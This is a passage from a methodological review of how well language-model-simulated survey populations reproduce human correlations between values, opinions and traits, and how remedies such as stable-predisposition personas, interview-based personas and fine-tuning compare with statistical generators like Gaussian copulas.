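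There is good evidence that models have learned which values go together, but this is general knowledge about values that could come from psychology textbooks, including descriptions of Schwartz's circle. A simulated population also needs realistic differences between people, which the researchers supplied in these experiments. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect the model's ability to act as instructed.

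Supplying values can still be useful for other purposes. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that demographic and personality traits are only proxies for the values that shape people's answers, so they build personas from value profiles in survey data. Using these personas to predict other opinions isn't circular, but using the same population as evidence that the model reproduces the structure of values is.

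### Personality instead of values

One way to weaken the objection is to describe people's personality and circumstances without mentioning their values. Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied whether GPT-4o could express human needs and values through simulated people in *Beyond words*. They conclude that GPT-4o has implicit theories about how people with particular characteristics would answer, and applies them fairly consistently.

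According to *Beyond Words*, a summary by the AI company Symanto, researchers created 7,290 personas from gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and ratings of the Big Five personality traits. The model reproduced seven of nine compatibilities and seven of twelve conflicts between Schwartz's values. It did less well on conflicts involving social change and minority worldviews.

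This is better evidence than a circle built from value prompts, because the model had to infer what someone like an extraverted young adult with a low income would value. However, each persona included all five personality traits, which are related to values and so made the inference much easier. Cultural background, which survey researchers often want to study, had almost no effect on the answers. The test also counts which relations are present, so it provides little evidence about whether they are too strong.

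The same personas answered a 24-item questionnaire about psychological needs, and their answers formed six factors, with every item in the expected one. The researchers then used a 40-item version that added two needs of their own, excitement and transcendence. Symanto reports ten clean factors and a comparative fit index of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

These results show that GPT-4o can keep narrow groups of items apart, even when it can't have learned the groups from published studies. But items about the same need have similar wording, which may be enough to group them. A nearly perfect fit may also mean that the simulated answers follow the groups more closely than people's answers do. Separate factors can still correlate too strongly with each other.

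### A direct test of nesting

A direct test would use the correlations between all 57 items instead of a map of value scores. There are 1,596 pairs of items, of which these three groups are the most informative:

| Pair of items | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow value | Two items on stimulation | 57 |
| Same higher-order value, different narrow values | Stimulation and self-direction | 234 |
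| Opposed higher-order values | Stimulation and tradition | 270 |

If values are nested, the average correlation should fall from each row to the next. The test would compare these drops in the simulated population with those among people. It would also use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio for each pair of neighbouring values to check whether the simulated answers distinguish between them. Researchers should report results with and without centring, since only the uncentred answers can reveal an exaggerated general tendency.

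Distinguishing nesting from the circular arrangement of values would also require comparing how strongly neighbouring values correlate within a higher-order value and across the border between two, as with self-direction of thought and tolerance. The difference may be small in people, in which case a simulated population with a large difference would be more neatly nested than the human population it represents.

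The personas should contain ordinary demographic facts about real respondents, so that researchers can compare each simulated population with those respondents' answers. A second human sample would show how much the correlations differ by chance. The researchers should also ask each item in a separate request, because the results of Hyland and colleagues suggest that earlier answers alone can make the items of a value correlate.

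No published study seems to have run this test with ordinary demographic personas. The closest, a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, reports how well items of the same value go together and how the 19 values are arranged, but not whether items correlate more within values than between them. The Lithuanian audit made that comparison for attitudes to work and found that subscales overlapped too much, but it did not measure values.

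Part of the test would need no new simulations. Rozen and colleagues collected answers to all 57 items from 300 demographic personas for nearly every model and temperature. Those answers could already show whether the narrow values stay distinct, although there are no matching people to compare the personas with, because they combined ages, occupations and hobbies at random.

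## Can the correlations be corrected?

Researchers can bring simulated correlations closer to human ones, but no remedy tested so far makes them match as closely as the correlations from two human samples match each other. Several popular remedies mostly hide the problem by making simulated people answer more randomly. The more successful remedies give each simulated person stable views, either invented or taken from a real person.

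### Why added noise misleads

Random answering weakens every correlation. Classical test theory gives the size of the effect:

observed r = r without random error × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose two answers correlate at 0.60 in a simulated population and at 0.20 among people, and every answer has a test-retest reliability of 0.70 in both groups. Without random error, the simulated correlation would be 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. If a researcher raises the model's temperature until reliability falls to 0.23, the correlation drops to 0.86 × 0.23 = 0.20, which matches the human value. But a simulated person's answers today would then poorly predict the same person's answers tomorrow.

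Stable differences between people can lower the correlation just as much. The table divides the variance of each answer into a part that both answers share, a stable part specific to that item, and chance. The correlation equals the shared part, and the reliability equals the shared part plus the stable part.

| | Shared | Specific, stable | Random | Correlation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
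| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Simulated | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Simulated, with noise added | 20% | 3% | 77% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Simulated, with stable differences added | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Bang and colleagues found that common remedies mostly add noise, at least with Qwen. They tested a higher temperature, several kinds of backstory, and diversity instructions, such as a reminder that real people often hold mixed views. These are the results for the op-ed survey, after adjusting the simulated answers to match the human percentages within each party:

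| | Correlation error | Correlations between issues, relative to people | Reliability, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Best diversity instruction | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Written life story | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

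The correlation error appears to be the square root of the sum of squared differences over all 91 pairs of items. If so, an error of 1.65 means a typical correlation is off by about 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the second human sample.

The best diversity instruction matched the human correlation level, but its reliability was only 42% of the human level, and all the remedies fell between 33% and 59%. When people repeated a survey after ten days, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. With these remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of simulated answers did so, which means a simulated panel would show about twice as much change of opinion as really occurred.

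Bang and colleagues checked whether noise explained the lower errors by making the same personas answer consistently. The correlation error rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, well above that of the original demographic persona.

Gemma's answers were much less random to begin with, and the diversity instruction did reduce its error, from 2.71 to 2.23, even when both kinds of persona answered consistently. That is still twice the error of a second human sample. Oddly, the instruction also made simulated members of the same party more alike with every model and survey, before any adjustment. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the spread within parties fell from 41% to 33% of the human level.

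A researcher who runs a survey only once will not notice inconsistent answers, but noise can still distort the results. It weakens the correlations between answers to questions on the same issue, which are strong among people. Stable differences can avoid this if they affect the answers to all questions on an issue together.

### Why matching percentages is not enough

Survey organisations routinely publish how many people chose each answer, often separately for each party. One possible correction is to adjust the simulated answers until they match these figures. Suppose 60% of simulated respondents answer 4 on a question and none answer 5, while 40% of people answer 4 and 20% answer 5. The adjustment would change a third of the simulated 4s to 5s.

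This corrects the marginal distribution without using any information about which answers go together. If simulated Democrats' answers to two questions are unrelated, adjusting each question separately leaves them unrelated. If the same Democrats give the highest answers to both questions, they will mostly still do so afterwards. The size of the correlation can change somewhat, because the answers have new values and the adjustment randomly chooses which 4s to move, but nothing in the procedure moves the correlation towards the human value.

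After Bang and colleagues matched the percentages within each party, correlations between issues were still 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma. Weighting the personas to match the published percentages hardly changed the correlation error either.

### Personas with stable disagreements

Bang and colleagues therefore developed Latent-Predisposition Personas, which differ from their party in lasting ways. The method starts with an ordinary demographic persona, including party and ideology, and has five steps:

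1. **Political engagement.** The software assigns high, medium or low engagement at random, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. A persona with low engagement rarely follows politics and forms opinions issue by issue.
2. **Value priorities.** The software rates six values as not very, somewhat or very important to the person, again at random. The values are tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism. They give people in different parties reasons to agree.
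3. **Issue deviations.** For each issue in the survey, the software draws a number from a normal distribution and converts it into a statement. A Democrat might be "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than most people with the same general politics.
4. **Sharpening.** The software raises the model's probability for each answer to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer.
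5. **Calibration.** The software adjusts the answers to match the published percentages, as described above.

Engagement determines how often a persona deviates from its party. This follows Converse's argument that only politically engaged people hold a consistent set of opinions. The normal distribution and the cut-offs that Bang and colleagues chose give these shares of issues:

| Engagement | About the same as the party | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
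|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

The deviations vary randomly between people but are fixed for each person. A Democrat with conservative views on taxes still holds them when asked again, and those views affect their answers to every question about taxes but not to the questions about veterans' care.

To compare the methods fairly, Bang and colleagues varied how randomly each type of persona answered and estimated each type's correlation error when its answers were 90% as reliable as people's.

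| | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best other method | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed survey | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, op-ed survey | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Gemma, spending survey | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six cases. Their error beyond that of a second human sample was 18% to 66% lower than the next-best method's. The smallest improvement, for Gemma on the spending survey, could easily be due to chance.

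The new personas' advantage depends on requiring consistent answers. With the settings that Bang and colleagues selected for each method, their error on the op-ed survey with Qwen was 1.68, no better than several of the noisy remedies. But the new personas reached 95% of human reliability, and their correlations between issues were 1.10 times the human level, close to the 1.06 for a second human sample.

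Removing one part of the method at a time shows which parts matter. All the errors below are for the op-ed survey.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| Without issue deviations | 1.85 | 2.36 |
| Without value priorities | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Same frequency of deviations at every level of engagement | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| Without sharpening | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Hobbies and routines instead of political traits | 2.10 | 2.51 |

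Issue deviations contributed most. Value priorities helped with Qwen but not with Gemma, and linking deviations to engagement made answers more consistent but slightly increased the error. The error was lower without sharpening, but this again reflects noise rather than a real improvement, since Qwen's reliability fell to 54% of the human level. The result for hobbies and routines shows that making a persona longer is not enough to correct the correlations.

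The language model may not need to be given the deviations. Bang and colleagues also used them to arithmetically shift the answer probabilities of ordinary demographic personas. With Qwen, this reduced the error at 90% of human reliability from 2.51 to 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the full method. With Gemma, it hardly reduced the error.

The method worked only partly with GPT-6.1 Sol. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match the percentages for the whole public, the method's error was 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. When they matched the percentages within each party, its error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for the best alternative. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on the issue, which made correlations within issues about twice as strong as among people. Bang and colleagues also couldn't sharpen the model's answers without its answer probabilities,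 although the answers were already at least as consistent as people's.

A more basic limitation is that the researcher has to name every issue in advance. When Bang and colleagues stated deviations for only three of the five issues, correlations involving the other two were as far above the human level as with demographic personas (1.53 and 1.55 times that level). Stating a few of a person's unusual opinions did not lead the model to produce others. All three surveys also concern American politics, where a party line is easy to define.

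The method would be a poor starting point for studying values themselves because it draws the six values independently. A persona is as likely to be strongly committed to both tradition and self-direction as to any other pair of values, although these two tend to conflict in people.

### Information from real people

Researchers can ask people about themselves instead of inventing individual differences. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The interviews covered people's life stories and views on society. Participants also completed several questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, and repeated them two weeks later.

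In a version revised in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant from different kinds of information. When the prompt included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions the model had to answer. They compared correlations across 72 items from the General Social Survey.

| Information about each person | Correct answers | Correlation level relative to people | Pattern score |
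|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 1.87 | 0.86 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 2.01 | 0.90 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Decision trees, with survey answers and demographics | 72.6% | 1.45 | 0.96 |

Combining interviews and survey answers improved both the level and the pattern of the correlations. The first principal component explained 24% of the variance, compared with 43% for demographic personas and 14% among people. This is good evidence that much of the excess correlation occurs because demographic personas reveal so little about a person.

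The simulations based on short self-descriptions came closest to the human level of correlation. But Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, since these simulations were also the least accurate and their answers had only 56% of the spread of human answers.

The decision trees help explain why some excess correlation remains. They use no language model and learned from other participants' answers to the question they had to predict, yet their predictions correlated 1.45 times as strongly as people's answers. Like the random forest in the study by Ku and colleagues, the trees make best guesses, which tend to correlate too strongly because they leave out much of what is specific to one answer. The language model's predictions correlated about 1.2 times as strongly as the trees' with interviews and survey answers, and about twice as strongly with demographics.

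Another part of the difference arises because people answer inconsistently. Simulations based on interviews gave the same answer 96% of the time when asked twice, compared with 80% for participants. On ordered items, participants' answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the average human correlation of 0.12 by 0.76 to correct for random error gives about 0.16, still well below the 0.24 in the interview simulations.

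Park and colleagues do not report whether subscales stayed distinct, so the overlap between traits could have increased or decreased. Cronbach's alpha for the Big Five traits rose from 0.79 with demographics to 0.91 with interviews and survey answers, above the human 0.84, so items measuring the same trait were probably too strongly correlated. It is also unclear how much interviewing is necessary. Removing 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, but the published results of that test do not include correlations. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, the startup valued at $2 billion, so independent replication would be especially useful.

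Other studies of rich personas measure how closely simulated answers match each person's own. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) built personas from a two-hour, 141-item survey of 124 Americans. GPT-4o's answers correlated with those of the matching people at 0.67 when it was given the fullest human-written personas and 0.62 when it was given only demographics. Each of these correlations compares one person's list of answers with the simulated list. A simulation can score well simply because most people prefer the same options, and GPT-4o reached 0.45 with no persona. The score doesn't directly measure whether people who give one answer tend to give another.

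### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, in this case on people's survey answers. Whether it helps depends on what the training rewards.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from twelve countries and tested them on six other questions. The most accurate model, based on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, gave the right answer 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7% before fine-tuning. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human standard deviation, and was only 11% for Nigerians. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its answers and left the spread almost the same.

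The loss of spread began before Ziaei's own training. Tulu 3 is based on Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers had 1.22 times the spread of human answers. The first stage of training it to follow instructions reduced that ratio to 0.59 and barely improved accuracy.

Ziaei trained Tulu 3 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer one answer in each pair. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it. A model earns the most reward on average under this scheme by always giving the most common answer, and the spread of this model's answers fell to 21% of the human level.

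Ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to assign a high probability to the answers people gave. If 70% of people with a certain profile agree and 30% disagree, the model does best by assigning those probabilities. Consistent with this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this method moved the variety of answers towards the human level in four models and three surveys, whether the answers were too varied or too uniform at first. Ziaei found a slight loss of spread with supervised fine-tuning, but always selected the fine-tuned model's most probable answer, which hides any variety in its probabilities.

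None of this guarantees the right correlations, because a model can learn the exact probabilities for each question and still combine a person's answers wrongly. There is some evidence that training can make combinations of answers more varied. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), an untuned model produced 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, compared with 340 among people. Fine-tuning on a small human sample greatly increased the variety.

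In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) measured correlations before and after preference training. They simulated 277 professional philosophers answering 100 questions on topics such as free will and the existence of God. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 pairs, each consisting of a philosopher's real position and its opposite.

| | Before training | After training |
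|---|---|---|
| Difference from the human distribution of correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Pattern score | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Average variance per question (0.062 among people) | 0.042 | 0.028 |

After training, the model's mix of strong and weak correlations differed 60% less from the human mix. But the pattern score hardly improved, so the correlations were still mostly between the wrong questions. The answers also became less varied, and on 15 questions the model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer.

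The low pattern scores are partly due to sparse human data. The average question had answers from about 53 of the 277 philosophers. If they skipped questions at random, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair, far too few for a reliable correlation, so even a perfect simulation would have a low score.

Fine-tuning seems to work better when the model also has detailed information about each person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, questionnaires and answers to the target questions. The model closed 62% to 77% of the gap between Claude's demographic simulations and people on each of six measures, three of which concern how answers are related. The median across all eight measures was 69%, compared with 28% for a version trained with demographics alone.

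Another option is to train a model on complete questionnaires, so that it learns how each answer depends on the previous ones. In Huang, Li and Shao's study of value items, this brought Cronbach's alpha much closer to its level in the human data. Text from a group, such as the Reddit posts used to train OpinionGPT, doesn't record which survey answers belong to the same person.

### How much human data each remedy needs

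| Remedy | Human data required | Effect on correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, diversity instructions, invented backstories | None beyond the personas | Weaker, often because of noise |
| Matching percentages | Published percentages for each question | Small improvement in level |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Published percentages, preferably by party | Error about a fifth to two thirds closer to that of a second human sample |
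| Preference training on philosophers | Thousands of individual answers | More realistic mix of strengths, little improvement in pattern |
| Interviews and survey answers | About two hours with every simulated person | Level falls from 2.83 to 1.74 times the human one |
| Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys | The same, plus other people's answers to the target questions | Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gap closed |

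Hiding other respondents' answers from the model also requires no human data, but it only addresses errors from generating several people in one request.

Latent-Predisposition Personas offer the most improvement for the least data, although Bang and colleagues used individual answers from one survey to choose the settings. Interviews cost far more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of questionnaires and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. The expense may be worthwhile if researchers want to ask the same simulated people many different questions.

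A researcher who has individual answers to the target questions can fine-tune a language model on them, but can also use simpler methods, such as fitting a Gaussian copula or training decision trees. Park and colleagues' decision trees reproduced human correlations better than any of their prompted simulations. Language models have a clearer advantage on questions that nobody has asked before, but without human correlations to compare against, researchers can't check whether a correction has worked.

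## What errors enter research that relies on simulated correlations?

Researchers who treat simulated correlations as human ones will usually overestimate how strongly opinions, traits and circumstances are related. Analyses that combine several correlations can even produce effects that the human data don't support. If some people have already answered the same questions, a simple statistical generator usually reproduces the correlations at least as well as a language model.

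### Sample sizes and regressions

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that simulated pilots can lead to human studies that are too small, which happens when the simulation exaggerates a correlation. Suppose a psychologist uses a simulation to decide how many people to recruit, and two answers correlate at 0.4 in the simulation but only at 0.2 among people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level, the psychologist needs about 47 people. A correlation of 0.2 requires 194. A study with 47 people would have only a 27% chance of detecting the real correlation.

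Regressions are more fragile, because each coefficient depends on several correlations. With two predictors, and all variables in standard deviations, the coefficient of the second is:

β₂ = (r₂ᵧ − r₁₂ × r₁ᵧ) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ᵧ and r₂ᵧ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The table shows an invented example.

| | r₁ᵧ | r₂ᵧ | r₁₂ | β₁ | β₂ |
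|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Simulated | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Simulated, overlapping predictors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.79 | -0.21 |

In the second row, a nearly irrelevant predictor looks important. In the third, the two predictors are so similar that the second coefficient turns negative, although both predictors correlate positively with the outcome. Subscales that overlap too much could easily produce the same change of sign.

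*Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues as evidence that synthetic data can match human averages but still give different regression coefficients. Kutzner and colleagues describe an example from Choi and colleagues' research on misinformation. The simulated data overstated how well attitudes predict who will share false claims and understated the role of people's social networks, which mattered most in the human data.

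Correlations can also be too weak when one variable comes from outside the simulation. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) correlated simulated answers with facts about the matching real participants that the prompts left out, such as numeracy test scores. For one choice between gambles, people's answers correlated with numeracy at 0.28, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol with demographic personas correlated at about 0.11. A simulated answer can reflect a person's numeracy only to the extent that the persona's details predict it. A company that links simulated answers to its real sales records could therefore underestimate how strongly opinions correlate with sales, even if the simulated opinions correlate too strongly with each other.

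### Indirect effects

Mediation analysis estimates whether one variable affects another through a third. The Lithuanian questionnaire comes from a study of whether employees with better attitudes to change perform better because they are more engaged in their work. Employees whose attitudes were one standard deviation better were 0.42 standard deviations more engaged. Among employees with the same attitudes, those one standard deviation more engaged rated their performance 0.39 standard deviations higher. The indirect effect is the product of the two, 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16.

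An indirect effect is calculated by multiplying two estimates, so if both are exaggerated, the result is exaggerated even more. The human estimates imply correlations of 0.42 between attitudes and engagement, 0.37 between attitudes and performance, and about 0.48 between engagement and performance. If a simulation made each correlation 1.5 times as strong, the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement would rise from 0.16 to almost 0.4. The median indirect effect across the 37 models was 0.42, and in five models it was between 0.69 and 1.19. The effect had the correct direction in 36 models.

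Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven paths whose indirect effects in the human data were not distinguishable from zero. When they combined the 3,673 simulated respondents from all models, four of the seven simulated effects were statistically significant and larger than 0.10 in absolute size.

| Path | People | All models combined | Models with the effect, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication to work → behaviour towards change → task performance | 0.04 | 0.13 | 10 |
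| Thoughts about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.09 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Task performance → behaviour towards change → counterproductive behaviour | -0.02 | -0.11 | 14 |
| Thoughts about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.05 | 0.23 | 4 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call these effects fabricated, which may be too strong. A small effect can easily go undetected in a sample of 263 people, and on all seven paths the simulated effect had the same sign as the human estimate. The models may have overestimated weak relationships that do exist. Either way, a researcher without human data would draw the same wrong conclusion.

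When the models' data are combined, differences between their average answers also affect the correlations, just as differences between countries do when two countries are pooled. This may partly explain why the last effect in the table is large in the combined data but appears in only four models when each is analyzed separately. Another reason is that each model simulated only about 100 employees, too few to detect many effects. The median model had two such effects out of seven, which is the more relevant figure for a researcher who uses one model. GPT-5.4 mini had six, although its average correlation between items was almost exactly the human one.

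### Predicting real people's answers

A company might simulate employees to learn how attitudes and engagement predict performance, then apply the resulting formula to its real staff. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this by fitting a regression to each model's simulated employees and using it to predict the performance ratings of real ones. They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

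Here y is a person's actual score, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average score. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives 0. R² is negative if the total squared error is larger than it would be from predicting the average.

A regression fitted to 70% of the real employees scored 0.28 on the other 30%. The regressions fitted to simulated employees averaged -0.14, and 20 of the 37 scored below zero. Four models matched the human-trained regression, with scores from 0.28 to 0.30, and GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest score, -1.79. Small differences between models mean little because the test included only about 79 people.

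Wrong correlations are probably not the only cause. If a regression had the right slopes but every prediction was 0.65 standard deviations too low, its R² would fall from 0.28 to 0.28 − 0.65² = −0.14. The simulated employees' answers did average about half a point lower than people's. Some of these regressions might therefore still rank employees reasonably well, but R² can't show whether they do.

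### Does a language model add anything to a statistical generator?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared whole populations using a score from 0 to 1 that combines five measures of similarity to the human data. Answer distributions and the pattern of correlations between items each make up 25% of the score, reliability and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance 20% each, and demographic differences 10%. They also calculated this score for the real answers of the 100 employees whose profiles the models had received, and for a Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees.

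| | Total | Distributions | Item correlations | Reliability | Indirect effect | Demographic differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted to other people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3, the best language model | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

MiniMax M3 is level with the copula largely because it scored better than the real employees on the indirect effect. Simulated answers can't be more realistic than real ones, but an indirect effect varies a lot by chance with 100 respondents, and MiniMax M3's happened to be very close to the value for all 263. Without this component, and with the other weights scaled up, the totals would be 0.93 for the real answers, 0.85 for the copula, 0.82 for MiniMax M2.7 (currently the second-best model) and 0.77 for MiniMax M3.

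The language models do better under other weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the indirect effect and demographic differences 30% each, the best model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70. Language models seem to reproduce some of the differences between managers and other employees, which a copula without profiles can't do.

The comparison may be unfair, because the copula needs human answers to the same items and the language model needs only profiles. To address this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built a copula that also used the profiles. It scored 0.93 in cross-validation, about the same as the 0.94 for a copula without profiles fitted to all the employees, so the profiles add little once human answers are available. This doesn't answer the objection, because the new copula still learned from human answers.

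The case for using simulated correlations is strongest for a new questionnaire that nobody has answered. MiniMax M3 scored 0.76 on the pattern of correlations without seeing any employee's answers, not far below the 0.81 scored by a copula using 163 people's answers. A generator that draws every item independently scored 0.01. Language models can therefore provide information about which items correlate, but that information loses most of its value once a researcher has a modest human sample.

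Prompted models also make poor use of human answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed six models the complete answers of three real employees, the average score changed from 0.664 to 0.658. Averaging the answers of all 37 models for each employee gave a score of 0.56, lower than any individual model's, because it removed much of the variation between employees.

### Realistic correlations between unrealistic people

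A simulated population can reproduce every correlation exactly and still contain people with the wrong combinations of answers, because a correlation involves only two answers at a time. Here are two invented populations, each made up of four people who answered three yes-or-no questions.

| Population A | Population B |
|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | No, yes, yes |
| No, yes, no | Yes, no, yes |
| No, no, yes | Yes, yes, no |
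| Yes, yes, yes | No, no, no |

In both populations, A and B, half the people say yes to each of the three questions, and the correlation between any two questions is zero. But nobody in A gives the same three answers as anybody in B.

Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare complete sets of answers. They define the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers. For a rating, this is the difference divided by the length of the scale. For a question with unordered options, it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they are not. The respondent coverage gap (RCG) is then:

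RCG = D(people → simulated) / D(people → other people)

The numerator of the RCG is the 95th percentile of the distances between each person and the closest simulated respondent, so 95% of people have a match at least that close. The denominator is the same percentile for the distances between each person and the closest other person. An RCG of 1 means that the simulated population covers people as well as another human sample would. A higher value means that some people have no simulated respondent as close as the match they would have in another human sample.

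They tested six models with 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies.

| RCG | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
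| Same models, percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models left human respondents uncovered and did worse than a generator that ignores every relationship between questions. Wrong answer percentages explain part of this, since correcting them lowered the models' RCG below that generator's, but not below the copula's. When Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the copula only to people outside the test, its RCG was 1.09 and 1.11, still lower than any model's on the same groups.

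Generating more respondents didn't close the gap. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, the three models tested at that size still had an RCG between 1.09 and 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey data, while independent draws reached 1.00. The models seem to generate some kinds of people extremely rarely.

Llama-3.3-70B simulated respondents who all resembled some real people, but it left out other real people, an error Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B also produced respondents who were unusually different from any real person. Both errors matter for market researchers who divide customers into types. Chidichimo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jia and colleagues in which simulated members of a Dutch panel formed different groups from the real members, even where the simulated answer distributions had improved.

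The RCG is a strict test because it uses the 95th percentile, which depends on the people who are hardest to match. At the median, three of the six models covered people better than independent draws in five of six comparisons, but the copula was still better than all of them. The six models are also fairly small or old. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on the election survey, but not as well as the copula.

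### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of simulated correlations is to guess, before fieldwork, which relationships will be strongest and what direction they will have. Simulated correlations often rank in roughly the same order as human ones, and in the Lithuanian audit all 37 models gave managers better total scores than other employees, as in the human data. A researcher with 20 hypotheses and money to test five could reasonably use a simulation to choose which five to test. But the simulation can't show that a relationship exists, because models turn very weak relationships into strong ones. It is also easy for a model to get the direction right if nearly all items in a questionnaire correlate positively.

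Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise accept using simulated pilot studies to estimate the direction of effects. They advise against using language models to calculate sample sizes or to replace a human sample. For calculating sample sizes, they recommend a copula or a similar generator.

Researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, reached a similar conclusion after trying to reproduce a survey of 996 Americans. They recommend simulation for exploratory research but not for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Their worst method for reproducing answer distributions was among the best at identifying the most popular answer, so a method that identifies the most popular answer can still be useless for estimating its lead.

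Kutzner and colleagues make some of the strongest arguments for wider use of simulated populations. Several of them work at Artificial Societies, a company that builds synthetic populations. They argue that simulation can reduce months of fieldwork to a few days. It also lets a researcher show the same persona two versions of a message, while a real person who has seen one version can't judge the other afresh. In their view, a simulated population's validity depends on what it is used for, so an error in its correlations need not rule it out for every use.

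In a 2026 study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, model predictions correlated strongly with the results of many social science experiments but overestimated the size of the effects. That supports using models to decide which messages and policies to test first. But the results don't carry over to every experiment. Chidichimo and colleagues, most of whom work at the same company, simulated 24 comparisons of how people rate a policy argument depending on who makes it. The average human effect was 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the models' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points.

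Even for exploratory work, Kutzner and colleagues want the averages, spread and consistency of simulated answers to be within the human range in every relevant subgroup. Most simulated populations tested so far have too little spread. The requirement seems too strict for generating ideas, where a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. Kutzner and colleagues also require realistic correlations, realistic experimental effects and a human sample to correct the results before simulated respondents replace people in a comparison between groups.

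The correction uses people for whom the researcher has both real and simulated answers:

corrected average = simulated average + (human average − simulated average among the people surveyed)

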